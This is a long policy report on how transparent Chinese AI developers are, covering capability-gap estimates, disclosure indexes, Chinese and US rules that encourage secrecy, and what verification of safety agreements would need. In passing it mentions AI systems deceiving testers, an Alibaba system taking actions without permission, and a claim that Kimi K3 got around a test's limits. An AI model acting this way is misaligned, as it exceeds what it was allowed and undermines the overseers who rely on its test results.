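# Limited transparency of AI research in China: its effect on international AI safety cooperation, and what communication could do

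## Background: who builds AI in China, and what transparency means

American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence. Officials in both countries have voiced worries about it, and scientists on both sides have called for common safety rules. Under such rules, a government that restrains its own developers will want to know whether the other government is doing the same. Its ability to check depends on transparency, which here means how much outsiders can learn about what a developer builds and how the developer tests and uses it. Much Chinese AI development is closed to outsiders in this way, and so is a good deal of American development.

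The AI discussed here is general-purpose AI, which the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. "Frontier AI" means the most capable of these models at a given time. The frontier moves every few months, so a frontier model in spring may no longer be one by autumn.

### The companies

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* divides China's AI developers into a few technology giants and a handful of start-ups. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, runs the chatbot Doubao, with about 380 million monthly users. Tencent, the company behind the messaging app WeChat, trains its own models and offers its chatbot for free.

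The start-ups are better known abroad. DeepSeek startled investors in January 2025 with R1, a model that rivalled American ones at lower cost, and followed it with V4 in April 2026. Researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing founded Z.ai in 2019 as Zhipu AI. The company makes the GLM models, and in January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to list on a stock exchange. Moonshot AI, also in Beijing, makes Kimi.

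Most of these companies release their best models with open weights, meaning they publish the trained parameters so anyone with enough computing power can run and test the models. Leading American developers mostly keep theirs on their own servers and sell access.

China has more AI developers than these six. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American labs with a changing group of dozens in China. An agreement with only the best-known Chinese firms might therefore not cover the one that leads next year.

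### The state

The state also backs its own laboratories. Several of them belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that started in February 2025 and presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe its members in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory do research and test models for dangerous abilities. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, also runs such tests. The China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) does research for the industry ministry and coordinates trade bodies, including the semiconductor association. Tsinghua University supplies many of the network's experts, as well as its address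 and telephone number. When Singer and colleagues wrote, CnAISDA itself tested no models and mainly represented China abroad.

Several ministries and agencies share oversight of AI. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes and regulates the industry. The Ministry of Science and Technology steers state research programmes. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, registers generative AI services before companies may offer them to the public. A national standards committee, TC260, writes the security requirements those services must meet. The registration rules do not apply to a model that a company uses only in-house.

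They also do not cover the People's Liberation Army, which answers to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission and uses AI for its own purposes. Civilian and military bodies are not always clearly separate. CCID, for example, offers testing services to the military industry and helps turn what it calls military-civilian innovation into products.

### How far behind the Chinese models are

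Most estimates put the best Chinese models about half a year behind the best American ones. The estimates vary widely, and much of the variation comes from people measuring different things.

The most detailed work comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. To get there it borrowed a method from psychological testing, item response theory, which treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability

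pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

CAISI estimated the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI then plotted ability against release date and compared the American and Chinese trends. DeepSeek V4 matched OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. It scored 800 points for ability, against 1,260 for GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison. Every additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than ten times as high.

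DeepSeek's own benchmark results were more favorable, and put V4 about level with American models only two months old. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 scored 90% and Opus 4.6, a model from the American developer Anthropic, scored 91%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not. CAISI had also fixed its list of tests before it saw any results. Even DeepSeek's technical paper, quoted in CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, puts V4 some three to six months behind.

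Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller gap. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and roughly matched GPT-5.2, released the previous December. On cyber tasks it matched a model from February.

CAISI has a stake in the comparison, since its parent agency, NIST, describes it as a key element in efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". But the research organisation Epoch AI, which keeps its own index of model capabilities, reaches a similar estimate. It finds an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, using data through the end of 2025. 80,000 Hours puts the lag at six and a half months and adds that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power.

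Smaller estimates of the gap usually measure something else. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser and an advocate of open models, estimated 4.4 months in September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Epoch AI similarly estimates four months for 2026. Both compare open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of where the models come from. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, gives a gap of around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* describes a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis with the same figure, where it is the difference in scores on a single benchmark, 81.1 for DeepSeek's newest model and 83.4 for Anthropic's. Converting that difference into months would require knowing how fast scores on the benchmark usually rise.

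Individual launches make the comparison fluctuate even more. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). K3 did rank third in the world that month on the index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. By mid-September it was ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In late November the top American model scored 65 on that index and the top Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, though a recent change of method had lowered the Chinese models' scores slightly. The same article projects that the lag could grow to nine months as Washington closes off access to chips and American companies guard against distillation, which means training one model on the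 outputs of another. The article also treats Epoch AI's gap of six to seven months as a general one, but Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measured only cyber skills.

All these figures come from models that outsiders could access, so they exclude any model that a company or an army in either country keeps to itself. That gap leaves room for suspicion. Qian, a research scholar at the AI governance institute GovAI, writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that benchmarks have consistently shown China months behind, yet people in Washington keep asking whether the benchmarks miss something or whether China has a secret advantage. Qian thinks these doubts reflect anxiety more than evidence. That may be right, but the suspicion is hard to refute with public test scores.

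### Open in what respect, and to whom

A developer can be open about some parts of its work and closed about others. It can release a model for download without disclosing its research methods, meaning the training data, code and techniques. It can also publish or withhold the details of its safety testing, including which dangers it looked for and what it found. Some companies publish a safety framework, a set of rules on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that issued or updated one in 2025. Developers also differ in what they disclose about the scale and purpose of their work, which includes compute (the computing power used to train or run AI, measured in chips or in total calculations, FLOP), the models they use internally, and any military use. Indexes that score companies on transparency tend to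 combine several of these into one number.

GLM-5.2 shows how a developer can be more open about some of these than others. Z.ai put the weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. CAISI downloaded them, ran the model on its own servers and reproduced two of the company's published scores, which is about as open as a model gets. The methods are less open, because an open-weight release includes the parameters but not the data or code used to produce them. Mozilla found that none of 16 notable open releases came with the data recipe required by the standard definition of open source. On safety, Z.ai reported no results for cyber capabilities, resistance to hijacking or the model's safeguards. It may have tested all of these without publishing the results, but outsiders can't tell. CAISI ran its own tests and found that the model refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none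 of ten tasks that involved building working exploits step by step. As for purpose, the parameters don't show who uses the model inside the company or which government offices have bought it.

Open weights do help answer one part of the last question, the scale of training. Epoch AI marks its estimate for DeepSeek-R1, 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as "confident", and the one for Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max as "speculative". The same pattern holds for American models. The estimate for an open-weight model from OpenAI is marked "confident", the one for GPT-5 is "speculative", and the entry for many other closed models is "unknown". Outsiders therefore know more about the training scale of the leading Chinese models than about that of the leading American ones. This may change, because Alibaba's newest large model, Qwen 4, is closed, as Tom's Hardware notes.

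Transparency also depends on the audience. The public can try a chatbot and read whatever the company publishes. Independent experts can examine a model's internals if they have the hardware. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for running it lists 64 or more AI chips, so most university groups can download the model but would struggle to run it. Foreign governments have money, chips and intelligence services, and a company or rival state can tell them in confidence what it would not publish.

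Governments can test a model before its weights are public, as happened with Kimi K3. The British and American institutes tested it together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after its launch, a few days before the planned release of its weights. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. The Chinese government, which regulates the developers, is separate from these three outside audiences and may know a great deal that they do not.

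### What an agreement would need to know

How much the two sides must disclose depends on what they want to agree on. A shared statement requires almost no disclosure. At the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, China and the United States both signed a declaration that particular safety risks arise at the frontier of AI, and neither had to show anyone a model to do so.

A confidence-building measure, a term from Cold War diplomacy, is a step that makes a rival's conduct easier to understand and predict, usually without setting a binding limit. It requires sharing some information. One example is an incident channel, an agreed line that one government uses to warn or question another about a serious AI event, such as the line that came out of the 2026 summits. Each side has to share facts about particular events, such as which system went wrong and whether it is still running,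 but does not have to open its laboratories to the other. When one side reports nothing, the other can't tell whether nothing happened or an incident went unreported.

A verified limit is far more demanding. Suppose both governments agreed that no developer would train a model with more than a fixed amount of compute. Verification means checking that the other party is keeping the agreement, which in this case would require knowing where its chips are and what they are computing, including at undisclosed sites. Open weights, the most visible part of Chinese AI, would be of little use because they come from training runs that are already over, and a government that broke the limit would be very unlikely to publish the resulting model.

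States can observe some of one another's activity from outside using their own satellites, signals intelligence and other tools, known as national technical means. A satellite can photograph a data centre but not the calculations inside it. Checking those calculations requires some form of access, and access sufficient to prove compliance may also expose secrets that a rival can exploit, a problem known as the transparency–security trade-off.

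A government that cannot prove its intentions may still try to make them believable with a costly signal, which is something it would be unlikely to do unless the intentions were real. Holding back a profitable model until safety tests are complete might count, but giving a speech would not.

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks involve only governments, Track 2 talks involve only non-officials, and Track 1.5 talks bring together outside experts and officials acting in a private capacity. CnAISDA is hard to place in this scheme. One of its leading figures, Fu Ying, is a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Singer and colleagues find CnAISDA's claim to government support credible but the exact relationship unclear. Foreign counterparts therefore have to guess how much of what CnAISDA tells them is the Chinese government's view.

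## What outsiders can and cannot see of Chinese AI development

Three recent indexes compare what AI companies disclose, and the Chinese companies rank below the leading American ones in all three. The gap is smaller than the rankings suggest because most American companies also disclose little, and part of it comes from how researchers built the indexes. The remaining gap is mainly that Chinese developers publish very little about what might go wrong with their models, though they publish a good deal about how they build them.

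### Points for disclosure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions each. ("Foundation model" roughly means a general-purpose model.) Thirty-four questions cover what goes into a model, such as training data, compute and cost. Thirty cover the model itself, including its design, risks and safeguards. The other 36 cover what happens after release, including who uses the model, how the company monitors for problems and whether it reports incidents. Each question is worth one point, which a company earns only if its public answer is specific enough.

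Two researchers scored every answer independently. They agreed 89.4% of the time and resolved their disagreements by discussion. The companies then had a week to respond to their draft scores, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

The website for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists DeepSeek at 32 and Alibaba at 26, both below the final average of 40.69. DeepSeek's score is between OpenAI's 35 and Meta's 31. Anthropic scored 46 and Google 41, while xAI tied for last place at 14. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three years.

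The two Chinese companies average 29, and the American ones average 36.5 without IBM. Excluding Writer as well, a business-software company that scored 72, leaves seven American companies with an average of about 31. Most of the national gap therefore comes from IBM and Writer, which sell to businesses and don't build frontier models.

The totals also don't show where each company earned its points. This table gives the percentage of available points each earned in seven groups of questions.

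| | DeepSeek | Alibaba | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model information | 75 | 75 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Compute | 44 | 11 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Data acquisition | 17 | 17 | 25 | 33 | 8 | 0 |
| Risks | 20 | 0 | 60 | 20 | 60 | 0 |
| Safeguards in the model | 20 | 0 | 80 | 40 | 80 | 0 |
| Usage data | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Monitoring after release | 0 | 0 | 57 | 43 | 71 | 0 |

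Both Chinese companies describe their model's architecture in detail and name the models it derives from, while OpenAI and Google score zero for model information. DeepSeek ranks third of the 13 companies for transparency about compute. It discloses how long its final training run took, what hardware it used, who owned the hardware and how it divides computing power among its teams.

The order reverses further down the table. Alibaba earned none of the five points for risks, and DeepSeek earned one. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, IBM and the Israeli company AI21 Labs tested their models for risks before release and published the results at launch. Neither Chinese company states what level of risk it would consider too high. DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI all scored zero on monitoring. The criteria there include whether outsiders can report a flaw without fear of a lawsuit, whether the company discloses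 security incidents and misuse, and whether it works with governments on testing.

These scores are somewhat old, since they describe DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, the companies' flagship models in spring 2025. Alibaba's newest large model is closed, so the company might now lose some of the points it earned for model information.

### Grades for safety

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on how they handle safety as well as what they disclose. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts, including Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing, then gave letter grades, each in the domains they knew, and could weigh the indicators within a domain as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades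 on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

| | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic | OpenAI | xAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | D− | D− | F | C+ | C | F | F |
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ | C+ | D− | F |
| Current harms | C− | C− | D− | B− | C | F | F |
| Safety frameworks | D− | D− | F | B− | C+ | D | F |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ | D+ | F | F |
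| Governance | F | D− | F | B | C | F | F |
| Information sharing | D | D | D− | B+ | B− | D | D− |

The three companies that failed overall were xAI (United States), DeepSeek (China) and Mistral (France). No company scored above a C+. Z.ai and Alibaba finished slightly ahead of xAI.

Z.ai and Alibaba did best on current harms, where they also beat Meta's D−. That domain relies heavily on public benchmarks of model behavior, which outsiders can run without the company's help. All three Chinese companies failed risk assessment, which depends on the company publishing its own tests for dangerous abilities. The reviewers found "little to no substance to assess" there.

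The institute admits that it often can't tell poor practice from poor disclosure, so an F doesn't prove that a company ran no tests. Z.ai answered the institute's questionnaire, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, and neither did xAI or Mistral.

Five of the nine companies have published a safety framework, and all five are American-owned. A published framework isn't necessarily strict. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. The reviewers could see this because they had the earlier promises for comparison. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek have published no framework, so outsiders would have trouble noticing if one of them lowered its standards.

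*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) covers 30 AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision, including five developed by companies incorporated in China. The researchers found a safety framework for only one of these five, Z.ai's, compared with half of all 30 agents. They caution that Chinese companies may comply with safety standards without documenting it publicly. With only five Chinese agents, a single overlooked document would change their share by 20 percentage points.

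The Future of Life Institute, though, says Z.ai has no published framework. The most likely explanation is that the two sources define "framework" differently. Staufer and colleagues counted general "safety and trust" documents such as Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, while the institute looks for stated risks, thresholds and people with the authority to act on them.

Public safety information is often missing for AI agents, whatever country they come from. An index of 30 agents has no public information for 135 of its 240 safety entries, and 25 of the agents had no published results from internal safety tests. Moonshot AI tied for the fewest entries filled, with one of eight. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with all eight.

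### Do the indexes undercount Chinese practice?

The three studies probably miss some of what Chinese developers publish, and language is the most obvious reason. All three teams took some precautions. A Chinese-speaking member of Wan's team did an extra round of searching for DeepSeek and Alibaba. Two native speakers checked Staufer's coverage of Chinese frameworks, and a researcher from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, led the work on Chinese agents.

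Alibaba's documents were hard to find. Wan and colleagues also had an AI agent search for information on the six companies that had not written their own reports. On 16 of the 100 questions, the researchers found material about Alibaba that the agent missed, and on 16 the agent found material that the researchers missed. The team combined the results, but given how much they differed, there is probably material that neither search found.

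Taking part also helps a company's score. Seven companies wrote their own reports for the transparency index, and these scored about twice as high as the reports the researchers wrote. A company that fills in the form can publish facts that researchers couldn't find by searching, such as its organisation chart. DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't write reports, although DeepSeek did respond to its draft score. Anthropic didn't write one either, but it still scored 46.

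Companies also report to the Chinese government. According to the Future of Life Institute, Chinese rules require them to file their algorithms with the authorities, assess a service's security before launch, keep records of where training data came from and make their models refuse certain requests. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, explains how to do the security assessment. It is formally voluntary, but regulators use it to judge whether a company has complied with the binding rules, and penalties can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. Regulators may therefore have answers to questions on which DeepSeek and Alibaba scored zero.

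Those files may still contain little about the most serious dangers. As of mid-2026, the institute found no binding national rule or standard in China that explicitly covered frontier risks or set out how to assess them. Its reviewers had a summary of Chinese law when they graded the companies, and the institute says the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect those regulations. Regulation seems to have raised their grades. China's newer limits on releasing models may have changed what regulators ask for since then.

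Some of the questions also suit American companies better. Wan and colleagues concede that their idea of accountability may be Western and that Chinese companies may work with their government in other ways. Three questions concern accountability and one concerns coordination with governments after release. Even with full marks on all four, DeepSeek would have at most 36 points, more than OpenAI but still below the average.

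The institute's grades for information sharing have a similar problem. They depend partly on whether a company reports to the G7 and has signed the European Union's code of practice, and China belongs to neither body. But this can't explain the failing grades for risk assessment, because a Chinese company can test whether its model helps with a cyberattack, and publish the results, as easily as an American one.

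Both larger indexes are also narrow, covering only three of China's dozens of AI companies between them. Z.ai never replied to Wan and colleagues, and Baidu and 01.AI declined to take part, as did Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia. ByteDance and Tencent appear in neither index.

### What outsiders can see

The weights are the best evidence available, and evaluators don't have to trust the company to use them. An evaluator who has the weights can remove a model's safeguards and measure what it can then do. American developers run similar tests on "helpful-only" versions of their own models, which are trained not to refuse requests. Outsiders need the company's permission to use those versions, but they don't need DeepSeek's permission to test its models this way. The British and American institutes also tested Kimi K3 and found its cyber abilities well short of the best American models'.

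Technical papers explain the reasoning behind a model's design and often give the size of its training data. They are weaker evidence of how good the model is. Of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues studied, only IBM and AI21 Labs published the code and prompts needed to repeat their capability tests. None disclosed how much of the test material was already in the training data. Readers have to take benchmark scores from both DeepSeek and OpenAI on trust until someone else runs the tests.

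Some of the monitoring happens inside China. Concordia AI, a group in Beijing, runs a platform that tests Chinese and foreign models for frontier risks and publishes the results. Its *State of AI Safety in China* reports, most recently in 2026, survey research, regulation and company practice. This is valuable because the group can read the Chinese documents, talk to the companies and run the same tests on American and Chinese models. But it can only test models it can access, and foreign evaluators can access most of those too.

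The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) has better access to the industry, but foreign governments would find its results harder to rely on because it is part of the state whose companies it evaluates. Chinese officials could fairly object to CAISI's tests on the same grounds. Either institute's results would be more convincing abroad if it published enough detail for the other to repeat its work.

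CAICT also announced in 2024 that 17 companies had signed voluntary "Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments", which it presented as a new standard for self-regulation. Staufer and colleagues treat signing them as one sign that a developer matters, alongside signing the commitments that companies made at the 2024 summit in Seoul. Outsiders can learn from the pledge what a company has agreed to do, but they would need test results or an audit to know whether the company did it. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers dismissed the pledges signed by companies without frameworks as "generic and used only as a reference".

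American pledges have the same weakness. Sixteen companies promised the Biden administration, among other things, to protect their model weights from theft. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published no evidence that they were doing so, according to research that Wan and colleagues cite. Some companies disclosed their measures only after being asked about them for the transparency index, and eight of the 13 companies in the index now disclose theirs.

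### What the weights leave out

Published weights don't show what else a company has trained. American developers also withhold models, but they sometimes describe them. Anthropic considered its Mythos model too dangerous to release without tight restrictions, but it published an assessment of the model's hacking abilities, so people who couldn't use Mythos still knew roughly what it could do. Anthropic chose to publish that assessment, and outsiders can't know what it or any other company has left out. A published framework at least creates an expectation that a company will disclose when a model crosses a threshold, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai haven't published one.

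How companies use models internally is nearly invisible in both countries. A developer may use a new model to write code or run experiments months before releasing it. OpenAI was the only company in the institute's index to explain how its outside safety tests relate to internal use. Its disclosure was not very reassuring, because the testing finished only after "some period of broad internal use". Among the three Chinese companies, Z.ai earned some credit for measures against threats from internal deployment, and it was the only one to return the questionnaire, which asks about internal use.

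Total compute is a more complicated case. For an open model, analysts can estimate the compute of one training run with a common rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model takes about six calculations per token of training data (a token is a short chunk of text) for each parameter the model uses to process that token. DeepSeek reported that V3, the model on which it built R1, uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That implies about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, close to Epoch AI's estimate for R1. Developers of closed American models usually keep both the parameter and token counts secret. Google told Wan and colleagues that publishing compute figures could help competitors, and "bad actors", work out its methods.

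But the formula covers only the final run. It leaves out failed attempts, smaller experiments and unreleased models, which can be a large or small share of the total. IBM put the cost of its Granite model at $10 million, of which the final pre-training run took only $2 million. The final run accounted for about 80% of the total at Writer. These were the only two companies in the index to disclose their full training compute, including research. Outsiders cannot tell whether DeepSeek or OpenAI is closer to IBM or to Writer in this respect.

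A model's weights do not show whether it has deceived its testers or been used in a crime. Outsiders learn about such incidents from the company, the victims, the courts or the press. Alibaba has shown that a Chinese company can be open about such problems. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers credited the company with responding properly when one of its systems took actions without permission, and praised it for disclosing its models' tendencies to misbehave. Yet neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek scored any points in the transparency index for reporting security incidents or misuse.

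The public record of incidents is longer for American companies than for Chinese ones, and it includes lawsuits that blame chatbots from OpenAI and Google for users' suicides. This does not show that American models cause more harm. Investigative journalists uncovered some of what the institute knows about the American companies, and the Chinese record may be shorter only because fewer people were able to look for incidents or publish what they found.

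Military work is the hardest to see. American officials accuse DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai of supporting the People's Liberation Army, and Alibaba and Z.ai deny it. Access to the models' weights can't settle the question, since an army can download an open model without the developer knowing. Contracts would be better evidence, but neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba discloses its largest government customers.

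American companies are more open than Chinese ones about having military customers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all dropped earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026, and their policies are public. How those customers use the models is less clear. When a journalist asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about the company's possible role in an American strike on a school in Iran, he said he didn't know how the military had used the system.

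## Why much of Chinese AI development is closed

Chinese developers keep some of their work private for business reasons, as companies everywhere do, and some because a law or an official requires it. American restrictions give them more reasons for secrecy. In 2026 the Chinese government also began treating the country's best models as assets that should stay in China, though much of what it has proposed is not yet law.

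### Business secrets

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that a company that releases a model's weights gives away a good deal of intellectual property, because anyone who downloads the model can study its structure. The company still holds back its training data and code, which would help a rival build the next model. American companies guard the same things, so this part of the secrecy doesn't need an explanation specific to China.

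Releasing the weights is a business choice too. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, explains that open releases help Chinese start-ups attract investors and recruits, and let people use models that the companies have too few chips to serve to everyone themselves. But free downloads don't pay for training. Alibaba released its third proprietary model in April 2026, six months before the Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on models. Thorbecke, in *Why China can't quit 'open' AI*, attributes the shift toward proprietary models to cost.

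### Data and secrecy law

China's data laws sort information by how much harm a leak could do. The internet regulator broadly defines "important data" as information whose leak may endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). A developer that trained on important data, or on "core data", a stricter category, has a good reason not to describe its training set to foreigners.

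The Commerce Ministry's draft controls of October 2026 would extend this protection from the data to the model. According to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a company could not export a model trained on core data and offered as a service, and would need a licence to export one trained on important data. This would apply even if the company sent only the weights abroad. One exception covers models for which important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data, if the company also meets several safety conditions. To use it, a company would have to work out what is in its training set and presumably show officials, so Chinese regulators could hold an inventory that nobody else sees.

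China has a state secrets law, with criminal penalties for disclosure. One person told Reuters that officials, at the meetings with developers reported in July, also discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology a national-security offence. If worded broadly, the offence might deter an engineer from telling a foreign colleague about a worrying test result, as well as from selling model weights.

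### Travel

Some of what outsiders want to know isn't written down. Researchers know which experiments failed and what worries their colleagues, and often share such things in person.

In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed official approval to travel abroad. According to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, some engineers previously only had to report their travel plans. Officials decide whom to restrict based on a person's importance to the country as well as rank or employer. A safety researcher who knows a frontier model well could therefore face the same limits as the engineer who built it.

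By September, the spouses and children of some executives also needed approval to travel, according to *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard. The rules restrict travel but do not ban it outright, and nobody outside the government seems to know how many people they cover. The accounts come from unnamed sources, and the industry ministry did not respond to Bloomberg's questions.

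Since September 15, a separate public rule has let officials stop citizens from leaving China if they have broken export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may harm the country's industrial or technological security, according to *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026) on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk.

### Military customers

Military secrecy hides more than commercial secrecy does, and from more people. An army may not tell even its supplier what it uses a system for. Procurement notices can show that a civilian firm sold something to a military buyer, but not how the buyer used it.

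Alibaba and Z.ai both deny supporting the People's Liberation Army. Alibaba sued the US Defense Department and officials there in June 2026, according to *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from 深圳市商务发展促进中心, a Shenzhen city office. If the American accusations rest on intelligence that the US government won't release, they are as hard to check as the companies' denials.

The October draft would close off more of this work. It would ban the export of high-performance AI agents used in defence, critical infrastructure or core government systems, according to the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

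### What American measures add

The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in 2022. The next year it stopped Chinese AI companies from ordering them through overseas affiliates, so many rented computing power from data centres abroad, especially in South-east Asia, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. They had little legal reason to hide this, because the US Commerce Department had previously advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

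That changed in November 2026. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs an American licence to use controlled chips to give Chinese-owned companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the US government's measure of chip power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second during training, 750 of them do 3 × 10¹⁷. A model on the scale of DeepSeek's V3 would then take

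(3.3 × 10²⁴) ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about four months. A model that needed 10²⁶ calculations would take more than ten years. A Chinese developer can therefore still rent enough for modest training runs, but it would need a licensed data centre for the largest ones.

The rule gives developers a reason to obscure who is renting the chips. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), it covers access through intermediaries, and exporters are supposed to keep records of whether a data centre's customers have Chinese owners. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the supplier must treat a data centre's refusal to provide enough information as a warning sign. In 2025 DeepSeek disclosed what hardware it had used and who owned that hardware. A company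 that rents chips abroad might now give investigators evidence by doing the same. Technical papers may become vaguer about hardware as a result, but the rule is too new for anyone to have measured this.

The American government may learn more than before from the data centres' records, but it will learn less about computing inside China, because chips made and installed there don't appear in American export records. Alibaba's chief executive has said that the company is training its next generation of Qwen models on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's.

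Company blacklists also discourage openness. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department held off adding more than a hundred Chinese companies to its trade blacklist, according to 深圳市商务发展促进中心. A company that might be added later has good reason not to publish anything that ties it to a military customer or a blacklisted supplier. In August the Pentagon told 30 universities to audit their work with institutions on one of its lists of risky research partners, according to the same source. If the audits lead to fewer joint projects, fewer Americans will know first-hand what Chinese laboratories are doing.

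American companies also accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models. A developer that had done so could hardly publish its full training data without revealing it. Withholding the data is weak evidence of distillation, though, because most developers keep their data secret. Chinese developers may also have something to hide from their own government. China's internet regulator was looking into whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' requests to Anthropic's Claude, according to a Gizmodo report cited in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни* (2026).

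Admitting a safety problem can hurt a company's business. In *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Gao and Huang (2026) argue that Americans use security worries to scare customers away from Chinese models. One of their examples is coverage of a claim that Kimi K3 had got around the limits of a test. A Chinese company that believes this argument has a reason not to disclose bad test results, whether or not Gao and Huang are right about the motive.

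Chinese secrecy, in turn, encourages more American restrictions. Several people in Washington told Qian that tighter controls on chips and distillation would put the United States far enough ahead to feel comfortable slowing down, but none of them could say how far ahead that was.

### The turn of 2026

Several of China's moves in 2026 can look like one policy of closing up. They differ a good deal in legal force.

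| 2026 | What happened | Status by late November |
|---|---|---|
| April | State planner ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, an AI start-up founded in China | Binding order |
| May | Approval needed for foreign travel by leading AI staff | Reported, with no published rule |
| June–July | Officials and developers discussed limits on foreign access to top models | Discussion only |
| September | Exit bans for some technology-trade violations | In force |
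| October | 23 AI technologies proposed for the export-control catalogue | Draft |
| October | Registration before exporting any of those technologies | In force |
| November | Alibaba released its flagship Qwen model without weights | Company decision |

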